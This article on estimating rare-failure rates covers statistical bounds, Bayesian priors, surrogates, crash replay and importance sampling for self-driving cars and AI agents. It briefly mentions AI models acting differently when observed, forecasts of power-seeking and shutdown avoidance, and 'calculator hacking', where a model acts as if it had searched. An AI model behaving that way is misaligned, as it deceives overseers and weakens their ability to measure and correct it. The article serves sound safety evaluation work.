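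For an AI agent this is often easier, because an engineer can run the blocked command on a copy of the files. In the earlier log of 10,000 tasks, a reviewer stopped 12 attempted deletions and no data was permanently lost. If replaying the attempts shows that four would have permanently destroyed data, the ceiling for permanent loss without the reviewer is 1 in 1,100. Ignoring the attempts would give 1 in 3,300. If nobody can replay them, counting all 12 is the cautious choice and gives a ceiling of 1 in 510.

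Interventions also cut tasks short. If a reviewer stops an agent at its third command, the agent never reaches the tenth, where it might have done something worse. The assessor should either continue the task on the copy or count only the part the agent completed. Replay can't correct for everything, because some AI models act differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

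Salako and Muhammad mainly asked how much detail a log needs. Their monitor can fail by intervening when it should not (a false alarm) or by allowing something dangerous (a miss). Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. They again used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate what an assessor could claim from logs with and without this detail.

The assessor in the example begins 90% confident that the monitor's chance of making either error is at most about 1 in 10 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a looser limit. As long as the monitor has made no errors, it doesn't matter whether the assessor distinguishes between the two types. But if the monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of error needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes it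 into account needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

That calculation assumes that each type of error has a probability of at least 1 in a million billion. If the assessor can defend a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because the assessor can't rule out that every monitor good enough to meet the limit errs only by raising false alarms. If that were true, a monitor that had missed a danger couldn't meet the limit, however well it performed afterwards.

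Leaving out the type of error therefore makes the assessment too optimistic, even though the method is designed to be cautious. When the log does not record the error types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

The numbers are illustrative. Salako and Muhammad did not derive their limits from the risk of a crash, and they assumed that analysts had classified every decision correctly. Still, recording the type of each failure when it happens takes little effort, and the type may be impossible to recover later. For an AI agent, a useful log would distinguish between files the agent wrongly deleted and files it wrongly kept.

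### Records from earlier versions

Most developers change their systems long before they have enough exposure to assess them. Suppose an AI agent completed 250,000 clean tasks before an update and has completed 50,000 since. The assessor can give each old task a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the effective exposure is

new tasks + w × old tasks

| Treatment of the old version | Weight | Effective exposure | 95% upper confidence bound |
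|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the count | 0 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Discount | 0.5 | 175,000 | 1 in 58,000 |
| Pool all versions | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Restarting the count after each software update is the safest choice if the old version had no failures, but a developer who updates often may never accumulate enough exposure. At its present pace, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one version.

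Waymo pools all versions in its public comparison, arguing that splitting the mileage would make the results less certain and that recent driving makes up most of the total anyway. It adds that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's stated purpose of comparing its service as a whole with human drivers. The company assesses the safety of each new release separately, using other tests before the release. A reader who applies the pooled crash rate to next month's software is assuming that the update doesn't increase the rate.

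If experience from before an update is discounted, it is hard to justify any particular weight. An update usually leaves the failure rate about the same and occasionally makes it much worse, and a weight of 0.5 describes neither case. Large regressions can be ruled out with much less new operation than small ones. After an update, 3,000 tasks without a failure are enough to rule out a rise to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rise to 1 in 50,000 takes 150,000.

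A more careful approach starts from the claim that the new system is no worse than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated what this claim implies about the new system's reliability. They considered an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case chance that it fails on its next demand is 11%. The table shows how failure-free tests reduce this chance. The second column uses the earlier formula for an observer with no prior knowledge, and the last assumes that the assessor also sees a 50% chance that the old system has no faults.

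| Clean tests of the new system | No use of the old record | New system probably no worse | Same, and old system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.0037% |

The old record helps most when the new system has had little testing. After 1,000 tests, the old record adds nothing unless the old system might be fault-free, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that either system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The observer in the second column gets a lower figure after 10,000 tests only by assuming from the start that very low failure rates are plausible. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also relies on some prior confidence that the software is fault-free.

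Littlewood and colleagues warn against the apparently cautious shortcut of using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse, because a lower failure rate is harder to detect in testing. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 10 demands or once in 100,000, and the new one is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 or once in 100,000. After 1,000 clean tests, an assessor using the old prior would effectively rule out the higher failure rate and expect one failure in 100,000 demands. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing those tests. With the right prior, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 3,600, or 28 times as high.

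The same reasoning applies when an unchanged system moves somewhere new. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is about to start in another. The company is 90% confident beforehand that the car would cause at most one fatal crash in 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% confident of at most one in 100 million. If it uses evidence from the second city alone, it needs 75.5 million miles there without a fatal crash. A clean record from the first city can reduce that distance, sometimes to zero, if the company has strong reason to think the second city is no harder to drive in.

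The benefit peaks at around 500 million miles in the first city. Beyond that, more failure-free miles there increase the distance needed in the second. This is because the company has not ruled out a car that is excellent in one city and poor in the other, and as the first record grows, this becomes the most likely way for the claim to be wrong. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a related method to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. It uses weather, route and traffic data to judge whether the new conditions are easier, and criticises the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it.

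All of these methods depend on how well the assessor can support the claim that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of support. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe shutdown, the new system should fail dangerously only where the old one did, so the claim is strong. If they fix a known bug, the assessor can look up how often similar fixes have made things worse. Retraining an AI model is harder to defend in either way, because it can alter the model's response to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly.

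## Counting evidence from design and testing alongside operation

The rule of three does not count the design reviews, component tests and simulations that developers carry out before a system starts real work. An AI agent needs 300,000 clean tasks to demonstrate that it permanently deletes data in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks, whether it can wipe a disk or can only move files to a recoverable bin. To use the earlier evidence, the assessor has to express it as a prior. A well-supported prior can cut the operating experience needed to less than a third, but an unsupported one can lead the assessor to accept a system with no operating experience at all.

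### How a convenient prior decides the answer

After 300,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, whatever anyone knew about the agent beforehand. A Bayesian calculation instead gives the *posterior probability* that the failure rate is below the target, given both the prior and the record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a 95% confidence level and a 95% posterior probability have "radically different meanings", although people use either to make decisions.

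The prior can decide the result when a record contains no failures, but has little effect when it contains many. Suppose two assessors both want to be neutral about an agent. The first treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second reasons that nobody knows even the order of magnitude, and treats each tenfold range between one in a billion and 1 as equally likely. The agent then completes 60,000 tasks without a failure. The first assessor now gives a 45% probability that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and the second gives 95%.

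Both assessors expressed an opinion about the agent without meaning to. Before any tasks, the first prior gives the agent a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting the target. The second gives it a 44% chance, because four of the nine powers of ten lie below the target. The number of clean tasks needed also depends on the range of the second prior. If the second assessor had stopped at one in 10 million instead of one in a billion, the agent would have needed about 106,000 clean tasks. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that some regulatory guidance suggests, it would have needed 192,000.

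A prior that seems cautious can also make high confidence easy to reach. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe an assessor who thinks that a program may have no faults, but that if it has any, every failure probability is equally likely. This assessor expects a faulty program to fail half the time, which seems cautious. But a program that bad would fail almost at once, so a short clean record is enough to rule it out. If the assessor starts with a 50% chance that the program is fault-free, 1,000 clean demands raise it to 99.9%. If the assessor instead thought that a faulty program would fail only once in a million demands, the same record would leave the chance at about 50%.

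### Working with the least favourable prior

Most assessors could not defend a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, but they might be able to defend one point on it, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some value e. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the system meets its target.

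Suppose the target failure rate is p, and the assessor is 90% confident that the true rate is at most e = p/10. The least favourable case puts all of that 90% probability exactly at p/10, because a system with a lower rate would be more likely to produce a clean record. The other 10% could lie anywhere above p/10. If it lay between p/10 and p, the system would still meet its target, and if it lay far above p, a few clean runs would rule it out. The least favourable place is therefore just above p, where the system misses its target but is hardest to distinguish from one that meets it.

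Only two possible failure rates remain. A system at p/10 completes n clean runs with probability e^(−np/10), where this e is the base of natural logarithms, and a system just above p does so with probability e^(−np). The posterior probability that the system meets its target is

0.9e^(−np/10) / (0.9e^(−np/10) + 0.1e^(−np))

For this to be 95%, the first possibility must be 19 times as likely as the second. It starts out nine times as likely, so

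9 × e^(0.9np) = 19

n = ln(19/9) / (0.9p) ≈ 0.83/p

For a target of 1 in 100,000, the agent needs about 83,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000. With any prior confidence a, and any value of e below the target, the formula is

n = ln(19(1 − a)/a) / (p − e)

For a 99% posterior, 99 replaces 19. The table keeps e at a tenth of the target.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most p/10 | Clean units for 95% | Clean units for 99% |
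|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7/p | 7.5/p |
| 50% | 3.3/p | 5.1/p |
| 90% | 0.83/p | 2.7/p |
| 95% | none | 1.8/p |
| 99% | none | none |
| Confidence bound, which uses no prior | 3.0/p | 4.6/p |

The conservative method needs less operation than the rule of three only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. With 99% prior confidence it needs none, because the assessor was already more than 95% sure. Raising the stated prior confidence from 90% to 95% removes the remaining 83,000 tasks, so anyone who wants to skip the test could easily do so by overstating their confidence.

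The method also needs more operation than the rule of three when the target is close to e. If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than half the target, the requirement is 1.5/p, but if they are 90% confident only that it is no higher than nine-tenths of the target, the requirement is 7.5/p. No failure-free record, however long, can support a claim stricter than e, because in the worst case the system fails at exactly that rate.

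The short test does little to screen out bad systems. If 1,000 systems fit the 90% prior in the worst way, 900 are good and 100 are bad. About 828 of the good systems and 44 of the bad ones will complete 0.83/p runs without a failure, so bad systems make up the intended 5% of those that pass. But if only half of the 1,000 were good, bad systems would make up 32% of those that pass the short test, compared with 6% of those that pass the full 3/p runs.

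Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and 244,000 clean tasks raise this to 90%. If the developer presents the 90% as a prior and then counts the same 244,000 tasks as the operating record, the result is almost 99%.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also show how much a conclusion depends on details of the prior that nobody has justified. With a uniform prior, the reactor software discussed earlier must handle 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* divides the possible failure rates into three ranges and keeps the uniform prior's probability for each, but assumes the worst within each range. The requirement then rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

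The least favourable prior depends on the question. The prior above is the worst case for the probability of meeting a target, but the worst case for the expected failure rate puts the 10% elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues (2020) show that using one question's worst-case prior to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic.

### Zhao and colleagues' answer to RAND

The 2019 and 2020 studies apply the method to RAND's question of whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that wants its cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, with one death in 9.2 billion miles. They use the constant-rate model, as RAND did, and the formula then gives these distances for a 95% posterior probability.

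| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| RAND's confidence bound, which uses no prior | 275 million |

An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has reached its goal therefore needs almost exactly RAND's mileage. To cut that mileage by three-quarters, the assessor must be 90% sure before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

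Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence on a separate safety system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop, because nobody can yet prove that the machine learning software steering the car is correct. The safety system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. An assessor would start with the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use, then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. For an AI agent, a backup that the agent cannot alter could play a similar role, since engineers can check the backup without understanding the language model. But retraining the car's software or the agent changes which dangers reach the safety system, so the old figure may no longer apply.

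The result can still be too optimistic if the model behind it is too simple, as it can be when logs don't record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Popov in which a conservative calculation that ignored a car's different modes of operation was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian calculation that included them.

### What a failure does to the argument

A death increases the distance needed far more under the conservative method than in RAND's calculation. One death raises it from 275 million miles to 435 million with RAND's confidence bound, and from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion with the conservative method's 90% prior.

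The distance rises so much because the least favourable prior changes. While there are no deaths, the worst case is that a good car only just meets its goal. After a death, the worst case is that a good car would be almost perfect, because an almost perfect car would hardly ever have caused that death. The record then suggests that the car is one of the bad ones. The calculation therefore needs a lower limit on the failure rate, for crashes that even perfect software could not prevent, such as those after a tyre bursts. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one death in a million billion miles, a distance that would take Americans about 330 years to drive. With one death, the distance needed is approximately

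n = (ln(19/9) + ln(p/limit)) / p = (0.75 + 16.2) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.6 billion miles

The lower limit made no difference to the required distance before the death, but it now accounts for most of it. With a limit of one death in a trillion miles, the distance would be about 920 million miles, and with no limit, no distance would be enough. If the assessor could justify placing the whole 90% at the company's goal of one death in 9.2 billion miles, about 500 million miles would be enough. An assessor who expects some failures should therefore decide beforehand the lowest failure rate a good system could realistically achieve.

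The gap widens with more deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 deaths and has to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, about 12 times the 6.4 billion that a confidence bound would need for the same claim. They compare the 79 billion with RAND's 5 billion, but RAND's figure was for the easier task of showing only that the rate is below the human one.

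A company may blame a death on bad luck and ask to continue testing until it has restored its earlier claim. For a car with a very long record before the death, the extra distance needed levels off at about 9.2 billion miles, because a car that only just met its goal would cause a death about that often.

Strigini and Povyakalo argue that such a severe response to one failure is realistic. Engineers accept some critical products because they believe that design faults are practically absent. When such a product fails, they normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and they stop relying on the original argument for accepting it unless they can show that the failure had another cause. This reasoning is convincing for a reactor's protection system but weaker for a fleet of cars or agents that everyone expects to fail occasionally, because a prior based on near-perfection was probably wrong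 for that fleet from the start.

### Where the 90% comes from

The obvious objection is that an assessor who cannot demonstrate a low failure rate by operation is replacing part of the missing operating record with an untested prior. Zhao and colleagues conceded in 2019 that finding support for a strong enough prior "remains an unsolved problem".

Expert judgement is a poor way to estimate a system's failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software safety expert sees few products and never learns the true failure rate of the reliable ones.

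A track record would be better, but it has to be long. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its systems meet their goal, a developer needs 29 comparable systems that all met it. The logic is the same as for the rule of three. If 90% of the developer's systems met their goal, the chance that 29 in a row would do so is just under 5%. Each system also needs enough operation to show that it met the goal. No developer of self-driving cars or AI agents has a track record close to this.

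Without such data, assessors must use judgement to set a confidence level, which they can give reasons for but cannot calculate. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, the assessor is 90% confident that a car will be no less safe in summer than in winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Those percentages are a good reason to expect summer to be easier, but they don't explain why the confidence should be 90% rather than 75% or 97%. At 90% confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones.

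The reply to the objection is that anyone who approves a system on a short record already relies on a prior, and the calculation shows how strong that prior must be. By the formula above, with the same goal of a hundredfold improvement, an assessor who was 95% sure after Google's first 1.3 million miles that the cars matched human drivers must have been at least 94.9% sure beforehand, even if those miles had involved no deaths. The driving would have added almost nothing to the assessor's confidence. Writing down the 94.9% lets others ask what supports it.

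The Sizewell B reactor was licensed without anyone stating how confident they were in the reliability of its protection software, or how confident they needed to be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system was more reliable than the plan had assumed, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage, part of the reasoning was apparently that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

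Bishop and colleagues worked out how much confidence that step requires. If an assessor has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the worst case is that the software fails every time if the doubt is justified. The overall chance of failure on a demand is then

x + y − xy

For this to be no more than 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, the assessor must be 99.91% confident in the stricter figure. "Fairly confident" is nowhere near enough. A little testing helps a great deal, however, because it quickly rules out software that always fails. An assessor who is 99% confident of a rate below 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only 1 in 95, but after 50 clean demands can claim about 1 in 1,750. (The Sizewell software later passed extensive testing that supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.)

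In a June talk, Strigini (2025) said that writing out the probabilities can show that a claim is "outlandish" and can also identify the missing evidence that might prove a more modest one. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest listing specific reasons to doubt the evidence, such as thin test coverage or a hazard nobody considered, and reducing the stated confidence for any that remain unresolved. They admit that how to calculate the reduction is still a research question.

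Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every prior that someone could reasonably defend, because they do not think the evidence has to support a single correct one. Suppose reviewers of an AI agent would defend anything from 70% to 90% prior confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the agent would then need 233,000 tasks without a failure at 70% confidence, or 83,000 at 90%. A developer who plans for 233,000 does not have to settle which prior is right, and still needs fewer tasks than the 300,000 required by the rule of three.

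## Learning about rare failures from near misses and simulation

Even with a well-supported prior, an assessor may need tens of thousands of tasks or tens of millions of miles without a failure. Engineers have therefore tried to gather evidence faster by counting less severe events, replaying past accidents with new software, simulating many dangerous situations, and extrapolating from the worst results of a small test. Each method requires less operating experience because it assumes something that ordinary operation would have tested.

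### From mild events to grave ones

A *surrogate event* is a frequent, mild event that an assessor uses to learn about a rarer, graver one. The simplest way to do this is with a ratio:

rate of grave failures = rate of surrogate events × grave failures per surrogate event

RAND's figures for American drivers, 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, imply one death for every 174 crashes. If that ratio also held for self-driving cars, a fleet with half the crash rate of human drivers would also have half their death rate. With the exact test, confirming a 50% lower death rate takes 1.8 billion miles, while confirming a 50% lower crash rate takes only about 10 million. But if the fleet's crashes were twice as likely to be fatal, its death rate would be the same as that of human drivers, and the crash count would not show this.

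Near-crashes are even more frequent. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers with video and motion sensors. It defined a near-crash as an event in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. The data contained 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, a ratio of about 11 to 1. A driver's expected number of crashes was 23% higher for each additional near-crash.

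The ratio varied with traffic density, road surface and road alignment. Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes help identify dangerous conditions, although including them made each condition look less dangerous than crashes alone did. Predicting the number of crashes is harder because it depends on the ratio. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking, notes that whether a surrogate is valid depends on what researchers want to learn from it. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), near-miss measures can rank events by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Many events in which two vehicles come within 1.5 seconds of colliding end safely.

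Whether a conflict ends in a crash or a near-crash often depends on whether the driver reacts. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, all 377 drivers in near-crashes reacted, compared with five of the 14 in crashes. The ratio between crashes and near-crashes for human drivers therefore partly reflects how often people fail to react in time. A computer does not get drowsy or look at a phone, so it may avoid a larger share of collisions at the last moment. But if the software does not recognise an obstacle, the car will not brake for it, and the fleet may have no near misses with that kind of obstacle before the first crash.

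Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports of driverless crashes with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Of the 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. An assessor who applied the human ratio to the driverless crashes would have expected 110 injury crashes, but there were 47. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the two percentages. The rest remains when only occupied driverless cars are counted, since 44% of their crashes injured someone.

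A surrogate event can also mean something different when the car is automated. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Counting tows would therefore greatly overstate how many serious crashes automated cars have.

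In these comparisons the human standard overstates the harm, but it might understate the harm from other software. An assessor can test a ratio if the more serious event is common enough. Suppose a fleet has had 38 near-crashes and no crashes. At the 100-Car ratio it should have had 3.4 crashes, and the chance of having none would be about 3%, so the fleet's own ratio is probably lower. Testing the ratio of deaths to crashes in the same way would require enough driving to expect several deaths, which is the amount of driving the surrogate was meant to avoid.

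### Replaying fatal crashes

Records of past crashes include severe events that a new system has not operated long enough to encounter. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later ran its taxi service. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements before impact from crash records, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in a simulator. This produced 91 simulations because they could replace either driver in some crashes.

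| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The software avoided starting crashes by driving normally, for example by staying in its lane and stopping at red lights. When it had to respond to somebody else's mistake, it did not need to brake or steer hard in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided. In the four crashes it made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path, and the software cut its impact speed by between 19% and 66%. In the three crashes it left unchanged, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Waymo's fleet later showed its smallest advantage on the road in this same kind of collision.

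The software avoided all 52 crashes, but at 95% confidence it could still fail to avoid up to 5.6% of similar crashes. Scanlon and colleagues also simulated only one version of each crash, without varying the estimated speeds and positions or the software's own performance. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company left out crashes that happened outside the conditions its cars could handle at the time.

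The main limitation is that people caused every crash in the sample. When software replaces human drivers, the new death rate is roughly

human death rate × share of crashes that remain + rate of deaths in new kinds of crash

Across both roles, seven of the 91 collisions (about 8%) still occurred. Applying that share to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives a rate of about 0.08. But if the software also caused one death per 100 million miles in some new way, the total would be 1.08, and the cars would be about as safe as human drivers.

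Records of human crashes contain almost no information about deaths in the new kinds of crashes that automated cars may introduce. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that software may fail in ways that people don't, and that other drivers may misread what an automated car is about to do. Waymo looks for such crashes with other methods, including hazard analysis and billions of miles of simulated driving. The Chandler study is fairly good evidence that the software avoids common human errors, but it provides little evidence about how often the software makes errors of its own.

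### Oversampling the dangerous cases

A simulator can create situations that have never happened, but a realistic simulation of ordinary use is as uneventful as ordinary use. With *importance sampling*, testers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for this by weighting each result:

weight = share of such cases in real use / share of such cases in the test

Suppose that one in 1,000 of an AI agent's tasks involves a folder with no backup, and that the agent permanently deletes data in 1% of those tasks. In all other tasks, a backup prevents permanent loss. The true failure rate is therefore 1 in 100,000. A tester who does not know this rate runs 20,000 tasks, half of them with no backup.

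| | No backup | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real tasks | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each result | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 10,000 test tasks | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted failures | 0.2 | 0 |

Dividing 0.2 weighted failures by 20,000 tasks gives the correct rate, 1 in 100,000. The tester would have needed about 10 million ordinary tasks to see 100 failures, so oversampling made the test 500 times shorter.

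This saving depends on knowing which cases are dangerous. If a backup had stopped working unnoticed and the agent destroyed data in one of the supposedly safe tasks, that failure would have a weight of 1.998, about ten times the combined weight of the other 100, and would raise the estimate to 11 in 100,000. Even without such a failure, 10,000 failure-free tasks with backups show only that the failure rate in those tasks is below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the overall estimate. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 failure-free tasks with backups, or separate evidence that the backups work.

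The tester also has to know how common the dangerous cases are. If folders without backups actually turn up in one task in 200, the estimate is five times too low.

A University of Michigan team found that this kind of method made evaluating an automated car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. According to Mcity, the university's vehicle-testing centre, the team removed long stretches of uneventful driving from its training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The team trained neural networks on these moments to control simulated vehicles, then tested a real automated car among them on highway and urban tracks.

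If the same reduction applied to RAND's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. But those miles would mostly test how the car responds to dangerous behaviour by other road users. They would be weak evidence about a sensor that fails in heavy rain, unless the simulation included both the rain and the sensor fault.

Testers also use simulation to look for failures without estimating how often they happen. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes work that uses machine learning to search for scenarios that make a car fail. This can find faults quickly, but if a car crashes in 50 of 1,000 deliberately difficult scenarios, it will not necessarily crash in 5% of real ones. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop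 testing, estimating the remaining risk and judging how far to trust the simulator.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

A test without failures can still show how close the system came to failing. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, uses the largest values in a sample to predict how often even larger values will occur. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, applied it to near-collisions from 250,000 km of driving. The resulting estimate of the rear-end collision rate was reasonably close to one from crash statistics. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses the same approach with field data from Volvo cars.

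Åsljung and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the result depends heavily on how engineers measure closeness to a collision. The near misses also have to be milder versions of the crashes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* reports a severe discrepancy in the 100-Car data between near-crashes in which a car almost hit the one ahead and actual crashes. A likely reason is that the drivers in those near-crashes reacted, while most of the drivers who crashed did not.

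Language models are easier to study in this way because a tester can give a model the same query many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows an unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look harmless if the tester tries it once. The paper's method uses the highest elicitation probabilities found in a small test to predict the highest one among a very large number of queries.

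An elicitation probability can be written as 10^(−z), where z is 6 for a chance of one in a million. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the most dangerous queries, z shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend a straight line through these points.

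Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries in a test of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two levels, z, the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, falls from 6 to 4. The forecast multiplies z by the same factor, two-thirds, to estimate the probability for the most dangerous 0.01%.

| Number of queries | z | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
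|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small changes in the data make a large difference to the forecast. If the second measured value had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1 in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the figure was 86%.

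Some of the misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the rest were wrong by more than 3,000-fold on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. This improvement matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

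Small risks from individual queries can also add up. If users send 100,000 queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well, with an average error of about 20-fold when they started from 1,000 queries. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often models would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were more accurate, but the researchers concede that a model's answers to such questions may not match how it behaves in open-ended work.

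All of these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is no longer true if an attacker learns from failed attempts. Even without attackers, a small test can miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including that phrase, and if it doesn't, the fitted line won't account for these failures. The phrase would appear about twice in 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries.

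### Forecasting failures before a model's release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews.

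Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. A standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before correctly predicted seven.

It was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers registered forecasts before the release. After it, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. The final test was therefore blind, but not entirely a forecast made before release.

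The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

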